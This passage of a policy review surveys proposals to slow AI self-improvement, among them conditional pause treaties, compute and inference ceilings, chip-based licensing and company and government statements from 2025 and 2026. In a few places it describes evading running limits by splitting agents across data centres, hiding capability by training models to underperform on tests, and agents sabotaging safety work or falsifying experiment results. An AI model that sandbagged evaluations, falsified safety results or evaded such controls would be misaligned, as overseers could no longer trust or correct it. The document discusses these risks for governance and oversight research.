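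The claim that the United States would lose little assumes that its lead is much longer than a month, which recent estimates support. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates four to eight months, but also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A rival could still use the month to try to steal a leading model, but MacAskill thinks most countries would gain more by attending the convention.

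Machine-learning researchers could help enforce the promise. MacAskill suggests a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists", whose members would pledge to stop research after the threshold unless the United States kept to the plan. This would be a powerful threat today if enough leading researchers signed. It would be weaker when it was needed, because an intelligence explosion begins when AI can do much of the researchers' work, and a company could then lose many of its staff and continue with its models.

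The plan would help most if the explosion took several months or a few years. If it took weeks, AI might be far more advanced by the time the delegates arrived, although the pause could start automatically. If it took decades, ordinary politics could probably handle it. One reader worried that governments might wait for a dramatic threshold while neglecting the harm that gradual progress was already doing.

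### Other triggers tied to automated research

The AI Futures Project proposes to start slowing AI development aggressively at roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its proposals are for American law, but it thinks they are promising for an international agreement too. Plan A, the longer scenario in the project's *AI 2040*, has a later trigger for a complete stop. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

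In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof lists measurements that might reveal a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms without better chips. Officials could track how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, what share of a company's computing power goes to models working on its own research, and how fast scores on a combined index of AI tests are rising. The blogger recommends using several measurements because no single one is good enough, and also suggests "circuit-breakers" that would automatically impose a slowdown once the figures passed a set level.

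Finke examines the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, but conditions for starting a pause raise much the same problems. An accurate condition is usually hard to verify. Inspectors could measure the share of computing power fairly objectively, but a company might raise it for reasons that have little to do with automation. The gain in productivity is closer to what matters, but measuring it requires judging how fast the work would have gone without AI. A council of experts could weigh all the evidence, but governments may not want to be bound by it, since the experts might be more cautious than the governments or worry about different risks. Companies would also have a strong financial reason to influence whatever condition the states chose.

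The United States and China have not agreed on even a general description of the danger sign that would trigger a pause. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, urges both governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow AI development. The phrase came from a post by Chinese state television, which wanted any talks to separate such threats from mere technological competition. The paper recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Anthropic has also called for a coordinated way to slow down, and The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* identifies recursive self-improvement as the trigger.

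### From the first measurement to the halt

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop frontier training once any company crosses Clymer and colleagues' first threshold, the point at which losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than losing half its researchers and engineers. The company could test this with a four-week trial in which some teams work without agents while others keep them but lose half their people. If the second group gets more done, the company has crossed the threshold.

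The company's engineers would notice before officials did, probably from their daily work and before anyone ran a trial. The table gives assumed delays for two versions of the treaty. In one, a safety institute visits every three months. In the other, American and Chinese auditors work inside the company, and the halt is automatic once they confirm the result.

| Step | Visits every three months | Auditors inside the company |
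|---|---|---|
| Officials learn that the company may have crossed the line | 6 weeks on average | 1 week |
| They run the trial | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The other country checks the result | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| The government orders the halt and training stops | 2 weeks | None |
| Total | 16 weeks | 6 weeks |

The harm done by a delay between the trigger and the halt depends on when the trigger goes off. Gan, an economist, models a scenario in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Because progress accelerates, the first half of that distance takes 15 months and the second only about three. If the trigger went off at the start, a 16-week delay would use up less than a quarter of the time and very little of the distance. If it went off at the halfway point, about 13 weeks would remain, so the halt would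 come three weeks after AI had overtaken the best human scientists. With auditors in place, the halt would come seven weeks before that point. An early trigger is therefore more useful than a precise one, at least if progress accelerates this sharply.

These figures assume that the government already has the legal power to order a halt. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that new American regulations routinely take 12 to 24 months and a single judge can then suspend them. In Gan's scenario, a government that started writing the rule when the trigger went off might not finish until after the transition was over.

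A government with the power to enforce a simple halt could do so quickly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. Employees could still look for ways to run models more efficiently, and companies that saw the halt coming could generate training data in advance. Stopping two rival countries at once is harder. Without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips before the other believed it had stopped. Plan A would avoid this by monitoring data centres closely, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. States that signed a conditional treaty would therefore have to start building it straight away.

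### Is a conditional promise easier to make?

The case for waiting is partly political. Scholefield, Martin and Barten observe that people may act only after seeing concrete harm, and want companies to report incidents so that the evidence reaches the public. MacAskill argues that a defined threshold turns a gradual process into an event that politicians can respond to, at a time when many more of them will believe in the danger. A pause would also be more useful then, because people would know more about the problem and have better AI to help them.

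One of MacAskill's readers noted that governments that do not expect an intelligence explosion might even offer larger concessions, because they think they will never have to make them. That would help to get a treaty signed, but some signatories would never have seriously accepted what they would have to give up in a halt, and they might resist when it was due to begin.

A conditional treaty would not stop any training runs unless the danger sign appeared. It would still cost money, because auditors, customer checks and chip monitoring would have to be in place beforehand. Much of this may be worth having anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, favours measures that are useful even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, including more openness from companies about how far they have automated it. The IFP does not propose a slowdown now.

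### Late, hidden or disputed signs

MIRI rejects waiting for a danger sign because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this criticism of its own trigger. By the time experts agree that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones, and experts may never agree. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that automated AI research could cause "major strategic surprise", but some experts regard this automation as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A panel that included both views could easily spend its first month debating whether AI had reached the milestone.

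A trigger could also be met soon after a treaty is signed. Suppose governments had signed a treaty in March 2026 that required a pause once AI was doing a quarter of a company's research and development with only high-level supervision. Anthropic would have crossed that line by August, leaving about five months to prepare, less time than Plan A's monitoring technology needs.

The best reply is to set the trigger low and begin with mild measures. The AI Futures Project wants to try moderate restrictions immediately, such as requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety research, so that officials have some experience before they need stronger ones. Some of its members would already slow development aggressively. A low trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm, but pausing for a month would do little harm. Stopping AI development for years over a false alarm would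 do much more, and governments would be reluctant to set a low trigger for such a long halt, so low triggers suit short pauses that governments can renew.

A company could also hide the danger sign by training its models to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on research tasks to bring out its real ability, and use other AIs to search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to underperform. Both methods require full access to the company, and neither would find a model in a government laboratory that the auditors did not know about.

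### Whether a short pause is worth having

Short pauses have a separate problem, which felipecalerof calls an overhang. If governments forbid large training runs for six months, chips and algorithms keep improving, and companies can train much more powerful models as soon as the ban ends. Progress then speeds up, and people may gain little or no extra time at the stage when they need it most. Instead of a short pause, felipecalerof prefers limits on the computing power companies use for research, which officials could tighten or loosen as evidence came in.

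This is a strong argument against pausing too early. It applies less to MacAskill's pause, which would come close to the dangerous period and is meant to produce agreements that outlast the pause. If the delegates reached no agreements, though, the month would have achieved very little. The post accepts that a full pause could be right if the danger rises suddenly or gives no good warning. But a treaty could not rely on a trigger if there were no good warning, because there would be nothing to measure.

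### Keeping the promise

A country in the lead would gain the most from breaking its promise just when the trigger went off. The AI Futures Project lists a government's change of mind among the reasons a planned slowdown might never happen. According to the Center for American Progress, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A treaty that binds both the US and China answers that objection only if each can see that the other has stopped. MacAskill adds that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal American models, cut off supplies or attack, and that political leaders might fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their power.

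Gan's model gives some support to the idea that rivals could keep such a promise. Both countries gain from a joint pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each of them less than the pause is worth, though they could still end up racing. But the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Either is long enough for a one-month convention but not for Plan A's five-year pause.

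A pause is also harder to enforce when the two countries have similar computing power. In the same model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China builds up its computing power faster than the United States while both wait for the trigger, the promise will be harder to keep than when they signed.

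## Keep the Future Human: limits on running AI as well as training it

A company can automate much of its AI research without training a new model by running many copies of one it already has. ControlAI and MIRI would ban some of that research. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed limiting how fast anyone may run an AI system, as well as a ceiling on training. Aguirre, of the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, rewrote the essay in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*, with new numbers and a fuller plan for enforcement.

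### The two ceilings

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) would initially cap the total computation used for any AI output, including the model's training, at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit on training. It would also cap the speed at which a model runs, initially at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

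In early 2025 no developer had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, so the first ceiling would have left every existing model legal. Aguirre calls computing power a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but says inspectors can measure it. The two ceilings are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that they probably won't prevent an AGI that could seriously disrupt society unless they are quite low, and leaves that danger to liability law and licensing.

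A 2024 version of the essay gave example limits of 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for running. Aguirre estimates that a model needs about 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person does. The 2025 version raised the training limit tenfold and the running limit ten-thousandfold, perhaps partly because the older limit applied to a single neural network, while the new one applies to a whole system of connected networks.

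An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can prove that their systems are safe. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing power needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the leading models followed the same trend, the training limit would have to drop to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years to hold capability steady. The limit on running AI would have to fall too, because better algorithms let a smaller model do the same work. The plan has no schedule for either reduction.

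### Why the rate of running matters

Aguirre describes AI development as a set of feedback loops, each faster than the last. Profits pay for better hardware over several years. Human researchers, with help from AI, produce a new model every year or two. AI systems can generate training data within months and write their own tools within days or weeks. Groups of AI systems might then find better ways of working together within hours or weeks. The rate at which the systems can run limits that loop. The final loop, in which an AGI redesigns itself, was "not yet possible" in 2025.

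A training ceiling does little to slow groups of existing models that work together. Aguirre argued in 2024 that many highly capable systems running in parallel at high speed would probably amount to a superintelligence, even if nobody improved the individual systems.

Keep the Future Human argues that AGI could lead to runaway self-improvement. Aguirre sees no barrier at the human level that would stop an AGI from improving itself, and people might ask it to. A limit on running AI would slow this down, because a company would have to choose between running more copies and running faster ones. For example, it could run a million copies at human speed or 10,000 at a hundred times human speed.

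### How much research the limit allows

The table gives the estimated number of human-speed workers a company would get from running a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 10^20 FLOP per second.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful speed | Chips achieve 10% of their rated speed, because they often wait for data | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Cost of one token | 2 FLOP per parameter | 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP |
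| Tokens | Useful speed divided by cost | 12 million per second |
| Words | 0.75 words per token | 9 million per second |
| Parallel workers | 7 tokens per second each, Aguirre's figure for human thought | 1.8 million |

Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a day's research gives a similar result, about 2.1 million working days of research every day. A model ten times larger would allow a tenth as many workers. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would allow more workers. The estimate also assumes that the model is as good at research as a person and leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

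Aguirre's own figures imply far fewer workers, only about 25,000, because they include an estimate of 560 trillion FLOP per token from a leaked account of GPT-4. That estimate is probably about a thousand times too high, since at 2 FLOP per parameter it would require a model with 280 trillion parameters. Even 25,000 is five times the number of technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate the leading AI companies together employ.

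The limit would have to be around 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second to allow only as many AI researchers as those companies have technical staff, about 5,000. That is the speed of 280 H100s and about 1/350 of the ceiling. It is also below the reporting threshold, which would let a company run about 18,000 AI researchers without reporting them. The 2024 example of 10^16 FLOP per second would have allowed about 180.

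### What counts as one system

A company could easily evade a limit on running AI if it could split its work among many systems that each stay below the limit. To prevent this, Aguirre proposes in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human to count every computation that could have changed a given output, including the model's training, the preparation of its data and any earlier AI outputs that the output relied on. The running rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

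Under this definition, two customers' unrelated conversations count as separate systems, even if the same chips handle both. A thousand agents running in different countries form one system if they read one another's results. In principle, the definition therefore covers systems spread across several data centres.

Measuring it is much harder. A meter on a chip can record how much the chip computes, but not which later answers depend on the result. Research agents can share their findings in short text messages, so a company could run five groups of agents in five data centres, each just under the limit, and pass messages between them. A regulator would have to find those messages to show that the five groups were one system. Monitoring inference is difficult in general, and it is especially difficult here because the regulator has to know where the output went as well as what the model was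 doing.

Under Aguirre's rules, successive training runs on one model add up, whereas MIRI's draft leaves that question open. The total for a distilled model, meaning a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, also includes the larger model's total. A developer therefore couldn't get under the ceiling by training in many small steps or by copying a large model's abilities into a small one.

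Taken literally, the rules would also give a self-improving system a fixed computing budget. A linked system that ran at the full rate would use 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. If the original model had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, the system would reach the first ceiling after 104 days, and that total would also count toward any successor it designed. This budget would restrain a closed loop more directly than the limit on speed does, but it would still allow a large amount of research. On the assumptions in the table, 104 days would provide about 220 million working days of research, nearly two centuries' work for 5,000 people.

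A company could also restart the count. Under Aguirre's rules, the count goes back only to the last point where a person made "a significant change to the input", and it excludes trial models that people chose to discard. A researcher who rewrote the agents' instructions every week, or picked the best of a hundred AI-designed models, could keep the total low. Treating research that people direct more leniently than a closed loop makes some sense, but the exemption would also cover most of the automated research that AI companies do today. The budget's effect would therefore depend on what counts as a "significant" change. Other parts of the plan apply the 10^27 ceiling only to training, and on that reading there is no budget for running AI.

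### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

For AI below the two ceilings, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes regulation based on what a system can do. It uses the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treats systems that are strong in all three as the most dangerous.

An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots are examples. An AI also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to work this way. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained to do. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent in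 this sense but not general, while GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case in some uses |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
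| Above either ceiling | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the last row describes an outright ban, which would hold until states agreed to lift the ceilings. Aguirre also wants to prohibit full AGI, but the plan does this indirectly, by requiring a guarantee that no developer can yet give. A regulator that accepted weaker evidence could license an AGI.

An AI system that does AI research by itself is autonomous, and if it works at an expert's level, it is also intelligent. If it is general as well, its developer needs approval before training it. A developer might train an agent only for AI research and argue that it is narrow and so needs only registration. Registration would be too weak a requirement, because a narrow system that designs better AI could still produce a general one. In a footnote, Aguirre writes that it would be wise to forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously, but the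 plan's key provisions don't include this ban.

### Licences built into chips

Aguirre would enforce both ceilings mainly through the hardware. The policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, compares the controls to those in modern phones, which install only approved operating systems and let owners lock them remotely if they are stolen. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that outsiders cannot read. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use the key to check and control how the owner uses the chip.

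The main control is a metered licence. The governor would license a certain amount of training or running, after which the chips would need a new licence. If each licence covered only a short period, the governor could switch off a model by refusing to renew the licence. A licence could also require signatures from more than one governor.

Chips could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. After a training run, the chips could certify which code and data the developer used and how many FLOP the run took.

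The plan would begin in the United States and then spread:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and fast-linked clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second need regular permission from a governor.
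3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governors report computing totals to it and to their own governments. Members restrict sales of advanced chips to states that stay out, and members can get technical help.
4. The agency receives reports directly from the hardware, and the ceilings it agrees with members become law in those countries.

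Aguirre argues that this requires little surveillance, because only a few companies make the chips and the meters need not reveal a customer's data or model. That is true of a limit on how fast a cluster runs, but much less true of the cause-and-effect definition, because someone would have to see what two groups of agents send each other to learn whether they are working together.

Aguirre also thinks that existing chips have what a first version needs, whereas Scher and colleagues thought that sufficiently secure chips were still years away. Both could be right. A simple lock may be enough for a company that mostly obeys the law, but a government that owns the chips has the time and money to break it, and one that makes its own chips could leave the lock out.

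Some people will object that the plan gives governments control over how everyone uses computing power. Aguirre accepts that the plan looks much like nationalising computation, but considers this far safer than nationalising the most powerful models themselves through a merger between governments and AI companies. Aguirre would also support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will.

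### Liability for developers

New regulation can take years. The EU AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Aguirre therefore wants legislators to act first on liability. Anyone who builds or operates an AI that is strong in all three properties would be responsible for the harm it does, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Victims could hold every company involved responsible, and the companies would have to divide the cost. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

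A developer could return to ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. It could also qualify by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the two ceilings, and would need only credible estimates of its computing power to show this. If officials set this threshold as high as the plan allows, a company running at just under 10^19 FLOP per second could qualify with nearly 180,000 AI researchers at work. Officials would need to set it much lower for liability to discourage automated research.

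Liability also works better for products than for research. An AI that spends a month looking for training algorithms inside a laboratory may harm nobody in that time, so nobody has a reason to sue. If it produces a superintelligence that people cannot control, there may be no court left to award damages. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and wants regulation to take over.

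### Ordinary services and the 2025 numbers

The running limit's effect on ordinary services would depend on how officials count computation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces on the order of 10^13 tokens a day, or about 116 million a second. Under the table's assumptions, this takes roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP per second, nine times the limit. Aguirre's appendixes suggest using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation when a model runs steadily. If officials applied this to all of OpenAI's chips together, the company would have to cut its service by almost nine-tenths. The conflict between the limit and demand would probably get worse, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

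If each conversation is counted separately, it falls far below the limit. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second for one customer uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, less than one H100 provides. Officials could lower the limit a thousandfold without affecting that customer. They could set it low enough to restrict large teams of AI systems doing research, but only if they could tell a linked team from thousands of separate customers.

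The starting figure of 10^20 no longer separates dangerous use from ordinary use, if it ever did. It allows far more research labour than any AI company employs, and current models can do much of the work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, reports Anthropic's statement in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Much of that help probably comes in sessions where a person sets the task, and a new task could restart the count under Aguirre's rules.

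The training ceiling has a similar weakness, since companies could have made the largest training runs of 2025 several times larger before reaching it. Aguirre has since put more weight on the dangers of autonomy. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, Aguirre's later paper "Control Inversion" argues that increasingly autonomous AI will take power from people instead of giving it to them. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute now also opposes the race to self-improvement itself (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

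## Proposals to restrict recursive self-improvement without a compute ceiling

A ceiling on computing power slows automated AI research only indirectly, and Aguirre's limit on running AI would still allow far more of this research than any company's staff could do. Other proposals target the research itself. In 2024, *A Narrow Path* proposed a ban on AIs improving AIs, alongside compute thresholds. Most of the proposals that followed in 2025 and 2026 are short public statements from campaign groups, heads of government and AI companies.

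### Duties for companies that hand research to AI

In April 2025 Clymer and colleagues listed the minimum measures they thought a company should take before AI agents take over its research. The list came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Tsinghua University wrote it with members of Western safety groups, so it has at least some support among Chinese scientists.

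They would not forbid any research. A company would take on four duties instead:

- Its staff must understand how the company trains and tests its models and how it decides they are safe, even when AI does most of this work.
- It must be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved.
- It must quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
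- It must protect its most important software against theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves.

Companies should meet the duties on understanding and detection by the time agents do most of their research. The duties on disclosure and security can wait until agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

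The duty to understand would prevent staff from letting an AI assess the evidence on safety unless they had a compelling reason to trust that AI. Clymer and colleagues worry that agents with goals of their own might sabotage the work. Such agents could plant dangerous goals in the next model through the training data they write, or falsify the results of safety experiments they run. People who no longer follow the details would probably not notice.

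To check on companies, governments could keep testing the models that companies use internally, and could interview or survey technical staff. They might also need new legal powers to step in quickly. The thresholds contain numbers, such as the loss of half a laboratory's researchers and engineers, but Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also estimated that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper appeared would not finish before the spring of 2027.

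The paper also describes a loop that a rule about "AI research" might miss because no human or AI would have invented a new algorithm. A model could improve itself by generating training data, learning from it and then generating better data, while its learning method stayed the same.

### What the AI companies have asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic urged AI companies to consider slowing down or pausing because of recursive self-improvement. Its proposed slowdown would apply to frontier development in general, and would require an agreed starting point and a way for developers to check on one another. In *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), the Future of Life Institute replied that it had called for a similar pause in a March 2023 open letter, with signatures from Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody had heeded the letter.

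In July, staff from several rival companies made a related request, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Clark). The signatories include the head of Anthropic and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

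On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wants outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, while progress continues. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

A company loses little by endorsing a limit that does not exist yet, and the companies' own plans go in the opposite direction. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that same month, the first of the company's three main goals includes building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI wants to work with that researcher on alignment and to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. The company could support common tests and incident reports without giving up any of these plans.

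The companies have a reason not to stop alone, since a rival would overtake them. But that is an argument for a binding rule, which would have to define the activity clearly enough to establish whether a company had broken the rule.

### The appeals of September 2026

On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, the civil-society groups AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the groups point out that each company now sets its own limit, measures its own models and judges the result. They want governments to use the companies' limits to set a common threshold that outsiders verify.

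An independent authority would enforce the rules. Developers would have to show the authority that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the developer's permission. Governments would also prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Both groups have backed plans that use computing power as a threshold, so their signatures do not mean they have given up on measuring it.

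Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had written an open letter ten days earlier. Global Issues reported that Türk wants the countries that host leading AI companies to require incident reports, verify what AI systems can do and make companies examine their effects on human rights. According to Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, Türk also urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers work out how to make it safe.

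In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) made the same demand and also asked governments to invest in hardware verification that could support a later agreement between the United States and China. Pressure on a few companies can begin without a treaty, while technology for checking chips takes years to develop. However, a government cannot tell if its pressure has worked unless someone inside the company can see whether people or AI systems are doing the research.

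### How far governments have gone

Brakel was responding to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by national leaders that the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. Its 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. According to AI Safety Connect, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed by the end of that week.

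The leaders declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. A fully closed loop of AI self-improvement would be hard to reconcile with that principle, but the statement does not oblige anyone to prevent one. It does not mention self-improvement, automated research or computing power, and it sets no limits.

They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

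Testing before deployment would come too late if "deployment" means public release, since the model might already have been doing research for months. The thresholds are more promising because one of them could concern skill at AI research, but crossing it would only lead to a meeting. MacAskill's proposed convention would also have states meet when a threshold is reached, but development would stop during their talks.

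The signatories also have limited power over the leading laboratories. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed, but the statement does not propose restricting sales of the company's chipmaking machines.

The table compares what each group asked for.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who must act | How others would know | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
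| Clymer and colleagues, April 2025 | Careless use of AI agents in research | Developers | Disclosure to governments, tests of internal models, staff interviews | Yes, but not as a trigger |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, if a slowdown becomes necessary | Companies and governments together | Verification that states have yet to build | No limit yet |
| AI Safety Connect, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, until it is safe | Governments, through an independent authority | Auditors who choose their own tests | Left to governments |
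| National leaders, September 2026 | Release of untested models | Companies, governments and UN members | Independent evaluation and shared incident reports | None |
| Brakel, September 2026 | Companies' use of recursive self-improvement | Governments, by pressing companies | Hardware verification for a later treaty | None |

### Routine development and self-improvement

AI Safety Connect's plan depends on turning the companies' own limits into a common one. By early 2025, several companies had safety policies that covered autonomous AI improvement, so governments could build on these. But the companies wrote their limits for different purposes. Google DeepMind, for example, described the risk as *misuse* of models that can speed up AI progress, which might not cover a company's approved use of such a model in its own lab. A company that expects its limit to become law also has a reason to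 set it high.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, it observes that people broadly agree on the danger but not on these signals. It expects self-improvement to come from many small, compounding gains in models and in the tools and software that connect them. If so, there may be no single event that a law could use as a trigger.

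The Institute for Security and Technology launched a project on recursive self-improvement with support from the Future of Life Institute. The institute intends to develop thresholds and response plans with AI companies, evaluators and government safety bodies. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

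Looking at the configuration makes sense because the amount of work AI does is a poor guide. Suppose AI writes 80% of the code at two companies. At one, engineers assign each task and decide which experiments to run. At the other, agents choose the experiments, train small models and use the best of them as the next generation of agents, while people read a weekly summary. A limit on AI's share of the code would treat the two companies alike, though the second is close to a closed loop.

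A regulator could instead limit how much a system may improve before a person has to approve the next step. If the second company's agents completed one round of improvement a day, and each round made their research 2% faster, they would be about 15% faster after a week, which a reviewer might be able to follow. After 30 days without a review they would be 81% faster, so a monthly check would be much riskier than a weekly one.

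Such a rule would still need to define a round. Retraining the agents clearly counts, but rewriting their instructions or giving them a new search tool can also improve them. Requiring approval for every such change would constantly interrupt ordinary programming, while a rule that covered only retraining would miss some of the gains in tools and connecting software that the Institute for Security and Technology expects to matter.

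### A limit on the results

OpenAI has suggested a limit on how capable models become, whoever does the research. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

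perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, a model that gives four successive pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8. This means its average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were good enough to continue. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass, but it said it had paused training and evaluation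 of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

One advantage of a perplexity threshold over a compute ceiling is that algorithmic progress would not weaken it. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same computing power, the FLOP total stays the same but perplexity usually falls, so the model would reach the threshold sooner.

Perplexity is a much weaker measure of what happens after pre-training. Post-training can make a model far better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and it sometimes makes those predictions worse. More inference or better tools can also increase what a model achieves without changing its perplexity. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and would have to rely mainly on those tests for automated research.

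Testers would also need text that the model had not memorised, and a way to stop a developer from making a model look weaker by adding errors to its predictions. Even with a perfect measure, a company could let AI do all its research as long as the resulting models stayed below the threshold.

### The case for limiting the activity, and the case against

A rule about who does the research targets the danger more directly than a rule about chips. Like the ban in *A Narrow Path*, it covers a company that trains no new models. It would not affect most users of AI, since few organisations build leading models. It also needs no yearly adjustment for efficiency, because a requirement that people choose every experiment means the same thing however efficient algorithms become.

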